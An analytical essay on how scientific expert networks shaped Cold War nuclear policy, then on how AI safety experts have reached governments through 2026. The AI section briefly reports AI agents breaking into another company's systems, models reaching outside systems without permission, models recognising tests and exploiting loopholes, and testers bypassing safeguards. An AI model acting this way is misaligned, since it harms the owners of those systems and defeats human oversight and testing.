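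The campaign against nuclear tests won the closure of one Soviet site but could not settle national policy. In Kazakhstan, a mass movement called Nevada-Semipalatinsk held rallies that the authorities would have broken up a few years earlier, and in 1990 the Soviet government agreed to close the test site there. That October, however, the military tested a bomb on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and the leaders of the nearest mainland region protested. Army officers in the new parliament argued for more tests as long as the United States continued its own. The movement had no effect on American testing.

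Supporters of missile defence used the new freedom too. Russian engineers who had spent their careers on anti-missile systems could now defend their work openly, and Americans who wanted to build such systems looked for allies among them. Evangelista calls these alliances "transnational antidisarmament coalitions". Physicists such as Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who under the old system had mainly needed to convince the people around Gorbachev, now had to win a public argument against well-connected opponents.

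Evangelista attributes the change to domestic structure, meaning how centralised a state is and how it is tied to its society. Outsiders struggle to gain access to a centralised state, but a leader they persuade can act on their proposals. They can easily gain access to an open state, but many other people there can block those proposals.

Neither centralised nor open states are always easier for expert networks to influence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network has a 10 per cent chance of reaching and persuading the leader of a centralised state, and an 80 per cent chance that the leader's order then holds. Its overall chance of success is 8 per cent. In an open state, the network has a 90 per cent chance of getting a hearing, but five separate bodies must then agree, and each does so 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of success there is 0.9 × 0.6⁵, or about 7 per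 cent.

Now suppose each state gets one new, sympathetic person in power. In the centralised state this is the leader, and the chance of persuading him rises to 50 per cent, so the network succeeds 40 per cent of the time. In the open state one of the five bodies becomes certain to agree, which raises the network's chance of success to only about 12 per cent. A centralised state can therefore change course very suddenly during a window of opportunity, a period when leaders are unusually receptive to a new policy. It can reverse course just as suddenly under the next leader.

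Evangelista accepts that his theory implies a network could more easily influence a state that became more centralised, but only if its leaders were receptive. He also points out that the American members of the test-ban network gained influence in Washington under President Clinton while their Russian colleagues were losing it in Moscow. This fits his theory less well than it seems to, because the American system was no more centralised in 1993 than in 1986. The change of president must explain most of the difference.

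Other scholars have reached the opposite conclusion about open states. *Nonprofit Environmental Organizations in World Politics* (1995) argues that transnational groups are more likely to succeed where society dominates the state, because such countries offer more points of access. Environmental groups can mobilise voters and consumers, so they gain much more from having many places to apply pressure than a dozen physicists with a technical proposal would.

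### One idea in three countries

The best comparison of domestic structures follows one idea through three countries. In the late 1970s, German Social Democrats and West European peace researchers developed the idea of "common security", which holds that neither side in the Cold War could be safe unless both felt safe. The German politician Egon Bahr took it to an international commission chaired by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister. Its members included Georgy Arbatov, head of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States. The commission published its report in 1982.

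Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, attributes the different results to how hard it was in each country to gain access and then build a winning coalition. In the Soviet Union, access was nearly all that mattered. Contacts between Western experts and Soviet institutes had almost no effect under Brezhnev. After Gorbachev took power, Arbatov became one of his advisers, and in February 1986 Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the superpowers could only be mutual.

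West Germany took about ten years to reach a similar point. Churches, trade unions and the Social Democrats took up the idea of common security, and by the mid-1980s the conservative chancellor, Helmut Kohl, was using much the same language. American experts had no trouble getting access to Congress, but common security remained a minority view in the United States. The experts did best when they asked for what the public or powerful members of Congress already wanted, such as keeping the ABM Treaty.

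Three countries are too few to isolate the effect of domestic structure. Germans, for example, had a separate reason to like the idea, because a European war would have been fought largely on German soil. Risse-Kappen also counts political culture as part of domestic structure, which makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove, because almost any difference between two countries can be attributed to culture. The Soviet part of the comparison is the most convincing, because the leader changed while the network, the country and the idea of working through experts stayed much the same.

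### Ten conditions for success

Researchers in other fields have proposed further conditions. The political scientist Anthony Zito collected them in a 2001 study of European acid rain policy, and Cross condensed them into a table. Seven are relevant to the nuclear cases.

Expert networks are more likely to succeed when leaders are uncertain, either because an issue is new and complex or because a crisis has discredited the old policy. The experts need access to all the senior people whose agreement is required. They should also get involved early, while they can still shape the terms of the debate. Zito found that experts in Europe did best before anyone knew what a change would cost.

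Cross considers the experts' cohesion the most important factor, and measures it by how a group selects and trains its members, how often they meet, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture. It also helps if rival groups are less united or less sure of their aims. Experts are thought to persuade more easily when they have respected numerical data, especially about natural systems such as the atmosphere. Finally, their proposal should fit what the institutions they address already value.

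Most of this research concerns economic or environmental policy, and Zito deliberately chose a case where he expected experts to do well. The nuclear cases suggest three more conditions for success. Networks did better when they had partners on both sides, which Bohr did not have. Their members needed professional standing, which led people to listen to IPPNW's doctors on burns and radiation but not on seismology. It also helped to propose something the other side could check, such as a seismic station or a shipment of uranium.

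### A comparison from outside the arms race

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, is probably the most admired case of expert influence. These chemicals included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that when CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. A small amount of chlorine can therefore destroy a great deal of ozone.

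The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica thinned severely each spring, which frightened the public far more than the earlier calculations had. In April 1987 specialists met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare their models' predictions for the rival proposals to control CFCs. That September governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to ban them.

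Haas gives much of the credit for limits on CFCs to a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. He has a good case, because the public could not see the damage and only scientists could link it to spray cans. But it also helped that a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes. American producers expected tighter rules at home and preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. And no government thought that giving up a refrigerant would leave it open to military attack.

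Scientists' agreement that chlorine destroys ozone was enough for governments to sign the Montreal Protocol, even though scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The decisive measurements from aircraft came out a few weeks after the signing.

### Scoring the cases

The table below scores seven cases against the ten conditions. An agreement between two governments requires both to consent, so where Moscow and Washington differed, the score reflects the less willing one. The Russian column concerns Moscow alone. The table omits the St. Louis tooth survey because it was purely American, and the nuclear winter research because it was not aimed at one particular decision.

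| Condition | Bohr, 1944 | ABM Treaty, 1964–72 | IPPNW, 1980–86 | Seismic stations, 1986–92 | Russia, 1989–92 | Uranium sale, 1991–93 | Ozone, 1974–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders uncertain or in crisis | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to those who decide | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Early timing | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
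| Cohesion among the experts | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | One expert | Yes |
| Weak or divided opponents | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Measurable evidence | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fit with leaders' aims | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Partners on both sides | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Professional standing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
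| Checkable proposal | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Influence on the decision** | None | Possible | Slight | Some | Declining | Strong | Strong |

These judgements are hard to make fairly when one already knows how each case ended, but they still help show which conditions cannot explain much. Every group had professional standing, including the ones that failed, so standing does not explain why some succeeded and others failed, and uncertainty explains it only slightly better.

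Fit with leaders' aims and the weakness of opponents are the rows in the table that match the outcomes most closely, and experts can do least about them. The seismologists had good data, Soviet partners and a proposal anyone could check, but Reagan wanted to continue testing. Neff had much the same advantages, and both governments wanted what he was offering.

The closer a proposal is to what a leader already wants, the more likely he is to adopt it, but he is also more likely to have done something similar anyway, which makes the experts' influence hard to judge. Experts can therefore matter most when a leader has decided on an aim but not on how to achieve it. In 1991 Russia needed money and the United States wanted Soviet warheads out of circulation, but neither government had thought of serving both aims with a fuel contract. IPPNW, by contrast, asked Gorbachev to extend a test moratorium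 that he had already begun.

### Problems with the evidence

Historians mostly study networks famous for having succeeded, which can make an irrelevant condition look important. If 80 of 100 expert networks have a Nobel laureate, 10 of the 100 succeed, and laureates make no difference, then about eight of the ten successful networks will have one. A historian who studies only those ten may conclude that laureates help. The historian would have to look at the 90 failures to see that about 80 per cent of them had a laureate too.

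In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista takes more care than most scholars to study failures as well as successes. The book follows nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to the first years of Boris Yeltsin, so its evidence includes long periods in which activists achieved little. It compares issues on which transnational groups were active with issues on which they were not, and times when leaders were receptive to new ideas with times when they were not. But all the comparisons come from one country's security policy, and nobody has a list of all the networks that tried to influence a government and left no trace.

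Participants also wrote much of the record, and some of them reviewed it. Herbert Abrams's 2001 review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* in *Physics Today* praises its "powerful argument" that movements such as IPPNW had changed policy in both superpowers. Abrams was a founding vice president of IPPNW, according to Harvard Medical School, but the biographical note with the review lists only his posts at Stanford. Evangelista interviewed many of the people whose influence he was trying to measure, including Velikhov, Sagdeev, Bernard Lown and Joseph Rotblat.

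He balanced them with less friendly sources, including a memoir by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. These men had reputations to protect too. Kornienko, for instance, maintained that he had briefed the foreign minister himself about the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk. If so, the minister did not depend on visiting physicists to learn what it was.

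Scholars' interests may bias the record in the same direction. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that researchers have produced dozens of elaborate accounts of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few sketchy ones of the economic pressures. Researchers cannot tell how much of the policy change ideas explain unless they know how badly the Soviet Union needed to cut its military spending.

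The hardest problem is that leaders use experts to justify what they have already decided. Gorbachev said that his views on security were "close or identical" to those of the European Social Democrats, whose support he was seeking. Risse-Kappen concedes that the network's ideas both persuaded Gorbachev's circle and helped it defend a change of course, and thinks the two effects cannot be separated. But there is some evidence of persuasion. Gorbachev came to power with clear plans for domestic reform but no worked-out foreign policy. In December 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet forces, in line with what European peace researchers and their Soviet contacts had been recommending. He could have made smaller cuts if he had only wanted to sound agreeable.

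### What the critics say

Other scholars doubt the theory itself. David Toke argues that studies of epistemic communities assume experts have access to policymakers, and that governments may handle a crisis better than outside experts. Cross replies that members of these communities often work inside government, where they have no difficulty being heard. The US government, for example, first brought together the American arms controllers Adler studied.

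Bohr and Szilard both worked on the Manhattan Project, and Bohr spoke to the president, but this access did not make either man persuasive. Officials can also choose advisers who already agree with them, which makes it harder to tell who influenced whom.

Ronald Krebs raises two more doubts. He suggests that experts may be serving their careers, or reflecting the culture and strategic interests of their own countries. He also thinks leaders consult them on technical details but seldom on basic questions of foreign policy, so that persuasion is "a rare and contingent outcome". Cross answers the first doubt by citing the generals who sit on the European Union's military committee. When their governments send instructions that break with the group's consensus, some skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

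Those generals come from countries that belong to the same union. The seismologists who met in Geneva in 1958 are more like the experts in most of the nuclear cases, and they ended up divided largely along national lines. The evidence on the second doubt favours Cross a little more. Whether a country should defend itself against missiles is one of the most basic strategic questions, and scientists may well have helped to change the Soviet answer.

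James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts have influence only as part of a political coalition, so they end up bargaining like everyone else. Cross does not directly rebut this argument, and her claim that experts carry more weight when they present a united position is compatible with it. The American cases strongly support Sebenius and Dunlop. Congressional allies used the evidence from Kazakhstan to win votes, and the same allies gave up the test ban when it became a political risk.

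Cross also disagrees with Haas about crises. In her view, uncertainty is the normal state of international affairs, and more of it does not make experts more influential. She cites cholera, whose causes scientists disputed for decades. Governments adopted the first international sanitary rules only after the scientists agreed in the 1890s, and no new crisis was needed. She adds that a group usually has to establish its reputation before a crisis if it wants to be consulted during it.

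### Which conditions survive?

Experts still need access, but meeting a leader is a poor measure of it. In a centralised state, they must reach someone who can give the order and is willing to listen. In an open state, they also need enough allies to stop others from undoing the decision. Bohr met two heads of government, but neither was willing to listen. The test-ban campaigners won a House vote in 1986 but lacked the allies to stop others from undoing it.

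Fit with a leader's aims and weak opponents are better supported by evidence as explanations for a network's success than anything experts control themselves. A network that asks a leader to abandon a central aim will probably fail, however good its science is, but it has a much better chance if it can offer a new way of reaching an aim the leader already holds.

Partners on both sides matter when rivals negotiate, because each government needs someone it trusts to explain the other's position. A proposal whose compliance can be checked reduces the need for trust, so it helps when distrust is the obstacle. Such a proposal did not persuade Reagan, whose main reason for nuclear testing had nothing to do with Soviet cheating.

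The case that cohesion helps is weaker but still reasonable. When experts are divided, officials can pick the advice they prefer, as they did with the seismic data in 1958 and with nuclear winter. The ozone scientists show that a group can leave important questions open if it agrees on the mechanism and the remedy. Acting early probably helps too, but Bohr acted very early and still failed.

Uncertainty and professional standing get experts a hearing but don't determine the outcome. Standing can even result from access. Risse-Kappen notes that Soviet reformers gained recognition as experts only when Gorbachev began to rely on them, and that other Soviet specialists continued to dispute their competence.

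Expert networks did not always need measurable evidence to influence policy. Evangelista finds that Soviet activists and their Western contacts also influenced policy on conventional forces and common security, where they had few technical measurements. The theory behind the ABM Treaty rested on hypothetical wars that nobody could test. Measurements helped most when they addressed an objection that officials were raising, as those from the stations in Kazakhstan did.

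## How have AI safety experts reached governments?

The Cold War networks drew most of their members from universities, hospitals and academies. Some AI safety experts also work in universities, but many work for the companies whose products they worry about. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had only about 600 people working on technical problems and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work.

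The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written by a fair sample of the people who advise governments. They include academics from Stanford, Oxford and Toronto, and staff of research groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. One works for Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. None lists a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) as an employer, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the report.

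Experts inside those companies see new models before anyone else, and officials may find them more believable when they warn about their own employer's product. But the employer may also gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Almost every claim about the influence of AI experts therefore requires separating expert advice from commercial interest. Historians of the Cold War seldom had to do this, because few of the physicists who opposed missile defence had money at stake.

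### Open letters and short statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

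The statement explained a technical risk to ministers by comparing it with two dangers they already took seriously. Even ministers who did not understand how the models worked could see that the people building them had signed. In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had organised a letter asking companies to pause training of their largest models for six months, but none of the leading companies did. The May statement proposed no particular policy, so rivals could all sign it, but nobody could later judge whether a government had followed it.

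Eight days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the experts had some influence, but they probably did more to make extreme risks the theme of the summit than to bring it about. Sunak had already met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, and in April his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. He also wanted Britain to be a centre of the AI industry, and ChatGPT had made the subject popular with voters.

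Doctors also took part. That same month, *BMJ Global Health* published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by five authors, some of them from IPPNW. Like Bernard Lown in 1962, they presented a danger from technology as a public health problem. They described how AI could harm people through manipulation, autonomous weapons and job loss, and joined the calls for a moratorium on self-improving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can and can also redesign itself. Doctors have much more authority on how unemployment affects health than on whether a machine could redesign itself. There is no sign that the article changed any government's policy.

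Later statements made more specific demands. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. A month later the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, gave governments a chance to discuss such limits. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some policy specialists at a meeting later that month called the Geneva discussion abstract and high-level.

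By late July 2026, 1,171 people, all employees of frontier AI developers, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate pause. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

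John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, said the statement would help to create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. If two companies would both rather slow down together than race, and only doubt about each other stops them, a public statement may reassure them enough to slow down. But if each would still prefer to race while the other slows, the statement changes nothing, because both gain by breaking their word. They then need a way to check on each other, and the signers asked the government to help build tools of that kind.

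The signers agreed on the problem more than on the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The signers are not yet an epistemic community by Haas's definition, because they do not share a belief about which actions would help.

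*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to do so to give society time to adapt. A week earlier, however, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman felt this breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. The break-in explains his change of tone better than the employees' statement does, although the statement's organisers had a proposal ready when the break-in happened.

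### Two scientific assessments

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit also asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio chairs the assessment. The British government commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of that panel. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can object to a finding but cannot remove it.

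The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that AI is improving quickly but unevenly, and that evidence for several risks has grown. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. Testing has also become less reliable, since models more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet escape human control permanently, but were improving in the relevant skills. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and models have advanced considerably since then.

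The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. The report makes no policy recommendations. This helps countries with different interests to support it, but makes its influence hard to trace, because a government can agree with all of its findings without acting on them.

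The United States did not nominate an adviser. Bengio said the US government commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The report therefore lacks the support of the government with the most power over frontier developers.

The United Nations has its own assessment, by a panel of 40 scientists and other experts. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

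The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), released in July, covers jobs, human rights, child safety, languages and the environment as well as extreme risks. Its conclusions on safety are close to those of Bengio and colleagues. The panel found that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking and that safety institutions are "embryonic", and, like Bengio and colleagues, it used the phrase "evidence dilemma". This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two reports share a chair and at least two other contributors, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir.

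In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) question the panel's independence. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund finance the panel, but the size and conditions of their contributions are not known, and its members have published no declarations of interest. The panel warns that developers assess their own models, yet takes much of its own evidence from developers. The critics also say it smooths over disagreements it was supposed to document. Dignum is not hostile to the idea of the panel, since she sat on the UN body that recommended creating it. The critics compare it with the UN's climate panel, whose summary for policymakers governments must approve line by line, which gives them a stake in the result but also a chance to weaken it.

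The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, which leaves plenty of time for review. The AI panel reports every year because a slower report would describe models no longer in use.

The best evidence that either assessment has had an effect comes from the policy specialists who met in July. Tanner and colleagues report that these specialists saw different international forums converging on a similar list of risks, partly because of the two reports. The specialists work on such reports and summits themselves, however, and listing similar risks still falls far short of agreeing on policy. In the written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

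### Testing models inside government

Experts can also join the government. Sunak's taskforce was led by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay warning about a race to build "God-like AI". It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities, and in November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on policy at OpenAI and later became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Haas calls this institutionalisation, and it happened within about two years.

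The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the leading models completed about half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to do so for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

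Such results give ministers figures that do not come from the companies and that they can compare from year to year. Officials can see both that the danger is growing and that better safeguards are possible. Few Cold War networks could offer such direct evidence. The nearest equivalent is the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet government decided how much access to allow, as the companies do now. The institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. The figures will also be too reassuring if a model behaves better because it has recognised a test.

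It is less clear how ministers have used the figures. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had published no bill. The institute's work may have helped officials prepare for cyberattacks, and it gave other countries an example to copy. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten members, who hoped to develop a common technical understanding of the risks, according to the American standards agency NIST.

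The American institute, which the experts had built within NIST, also lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But in June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary system under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model. He put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of it and gave NIST only a consulting role.

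Anthropic's own tests probably influenced that order more than the institutes did. The company had told the administration about Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into secure computer systems. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Mythos had "spooked the federal government". Safety researchers had warned about AI-assisted hacking for years, but officials acted after a company showed them a model that could do it, and mainly on cybersecurity.

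### Three state laws

American experts have had their clearest successes in state legislatures, although the first attempt failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and to have a way to shut them down. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

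On the day he vetoed SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academics, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise him on what to do instead. Their working group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also favoured assessment by outsiders. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow many of these recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

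| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

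SB 53 is strong evidence of expert influence because anyone can compare the recommendations with the clauses of the law, and because Governor Newsom had shown that he would reject a different bill on the same subject. Like the American and Russian officials who adopted Thomas Neff's idea for warhead uranium, Newsom seems to have known what he wanted before he knew how to do it. He wanted to regulate AI without driving the industry away, and his experts supplied the method.

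Companies' interests limited what the experts could achieve. SB 53 largely made compulsory what the leading developers already did voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed it. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits. Public opinion gave them a reason to pass a law but does not explain its particular clauses. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development.

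In New York, Alex Bores, a legislator with a master's degree in computer science, co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators bring it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the largest fines. Experts had helped bring the subject to the legislature, but the companies and the governor had more influence on the final text.

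Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Safety experts had asked for outside checks in California and failed to get them. California's law gave later legislatures a text to build on, so the working group's influence may have spread further than its members intended. But by July 2026 Illinois legislators also had the example of Mythos, and may have wanted audits even without advice from experts.

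### From Bletchley to Paris

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks describing which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop development. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

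Experts at METR, a non-profit that tests models, proposed the idea for these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. The British government then asked other companies for theirs before the Bletchley summit. The summits helped make the idea common practice in less than two years. Companies also had reason to like it, because they write the frameworks themselves and can change them.

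The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Vance also warned that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (Axios, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Amodei called the meeting a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

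Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI as possible reasons for the shift away from safety. The evidence of danger had not weakened. Bengio's team had published the first full International AI Safety Report, with advisers from 30 countries, less than two weeks before the summit. But Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden in January, and the French hosts wanted to attract investment. The report did not keep safety at the top of the agenda once the leaders' aims had changed.

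AI company executives kept their access to governments when interest in safety declined. In June 2026, France invited the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies. The leaders' most concrete commitments on AI concerned children's safety online.

Whittlestone recommends proposals that reduce risks and also serve aims governments already have, such as national security or economic growth. The nuclear cases support this advice. She also advises experts to have policies ready for when interest returns, perhaps after an accident.

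### The resignations of September 2026

Interest returned in the summer of 2026, and a resignation then brought the subject to a much larger audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards AI that improves itself. The post received more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Three days later Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, said he had resigned too.

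People who give up a well-paid job to deliver a warning show that they mean it, which signing a letter does not, but their sincerity does not make the estimate correct. Hubinger's 10 per cent was a personal judgement that nobody could check, whereas the scientists in St. Louis could check their tooth results against the strontium in milk. The figure was easy to understand and repeat, but citing it could not settle an argument with someone who thought the risk was close to zero.

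Company leaders responded within days. Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped other companies would do the same, according to *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026). On 12 September Amodei set out a three-step plan for pacing development. Both men had supported pacing since July, so the resignations probably affected the timing of their statements more than their views. A coordinated slowdown could also benefit companies that are already ahead, although they would lose sales and there is no evidence that this advantage motivated either man.

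Trump was not persuaded. When asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and that his worry was losing to China. Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported that three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. The next day he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

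His answers were about competition and barely addressed the experts' argument about control. More evidence that models are dangerous would not have answered his objection, just as better seismology did not answer Reagan's. Coxon responded that the United States should coordinate with other countries, since a race with China could be equally dangerous. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most of the administration wanted to speed up AI, but that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were worried. The source also said that by then the leading companies were putting more effort into working with legislators than into convincing the president.

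In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the Frontier Act, which would place independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for emergencies. Its supporters ranged from Bernie Sanders on the left to the Republican Anna Paulina Luna. When a group of Democrats asked the House to delay its recess and pass safeguards, the speaker, Mike Johnson, replied that rushing would lose the race to China.

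### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the warnings a conspiracy, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI. The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
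- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that problems are fixed

The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and left open the possibility of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

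Incidents had the most visible influence on the accord's text. The companies promised to make sure that their models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this promise to a series of disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own.

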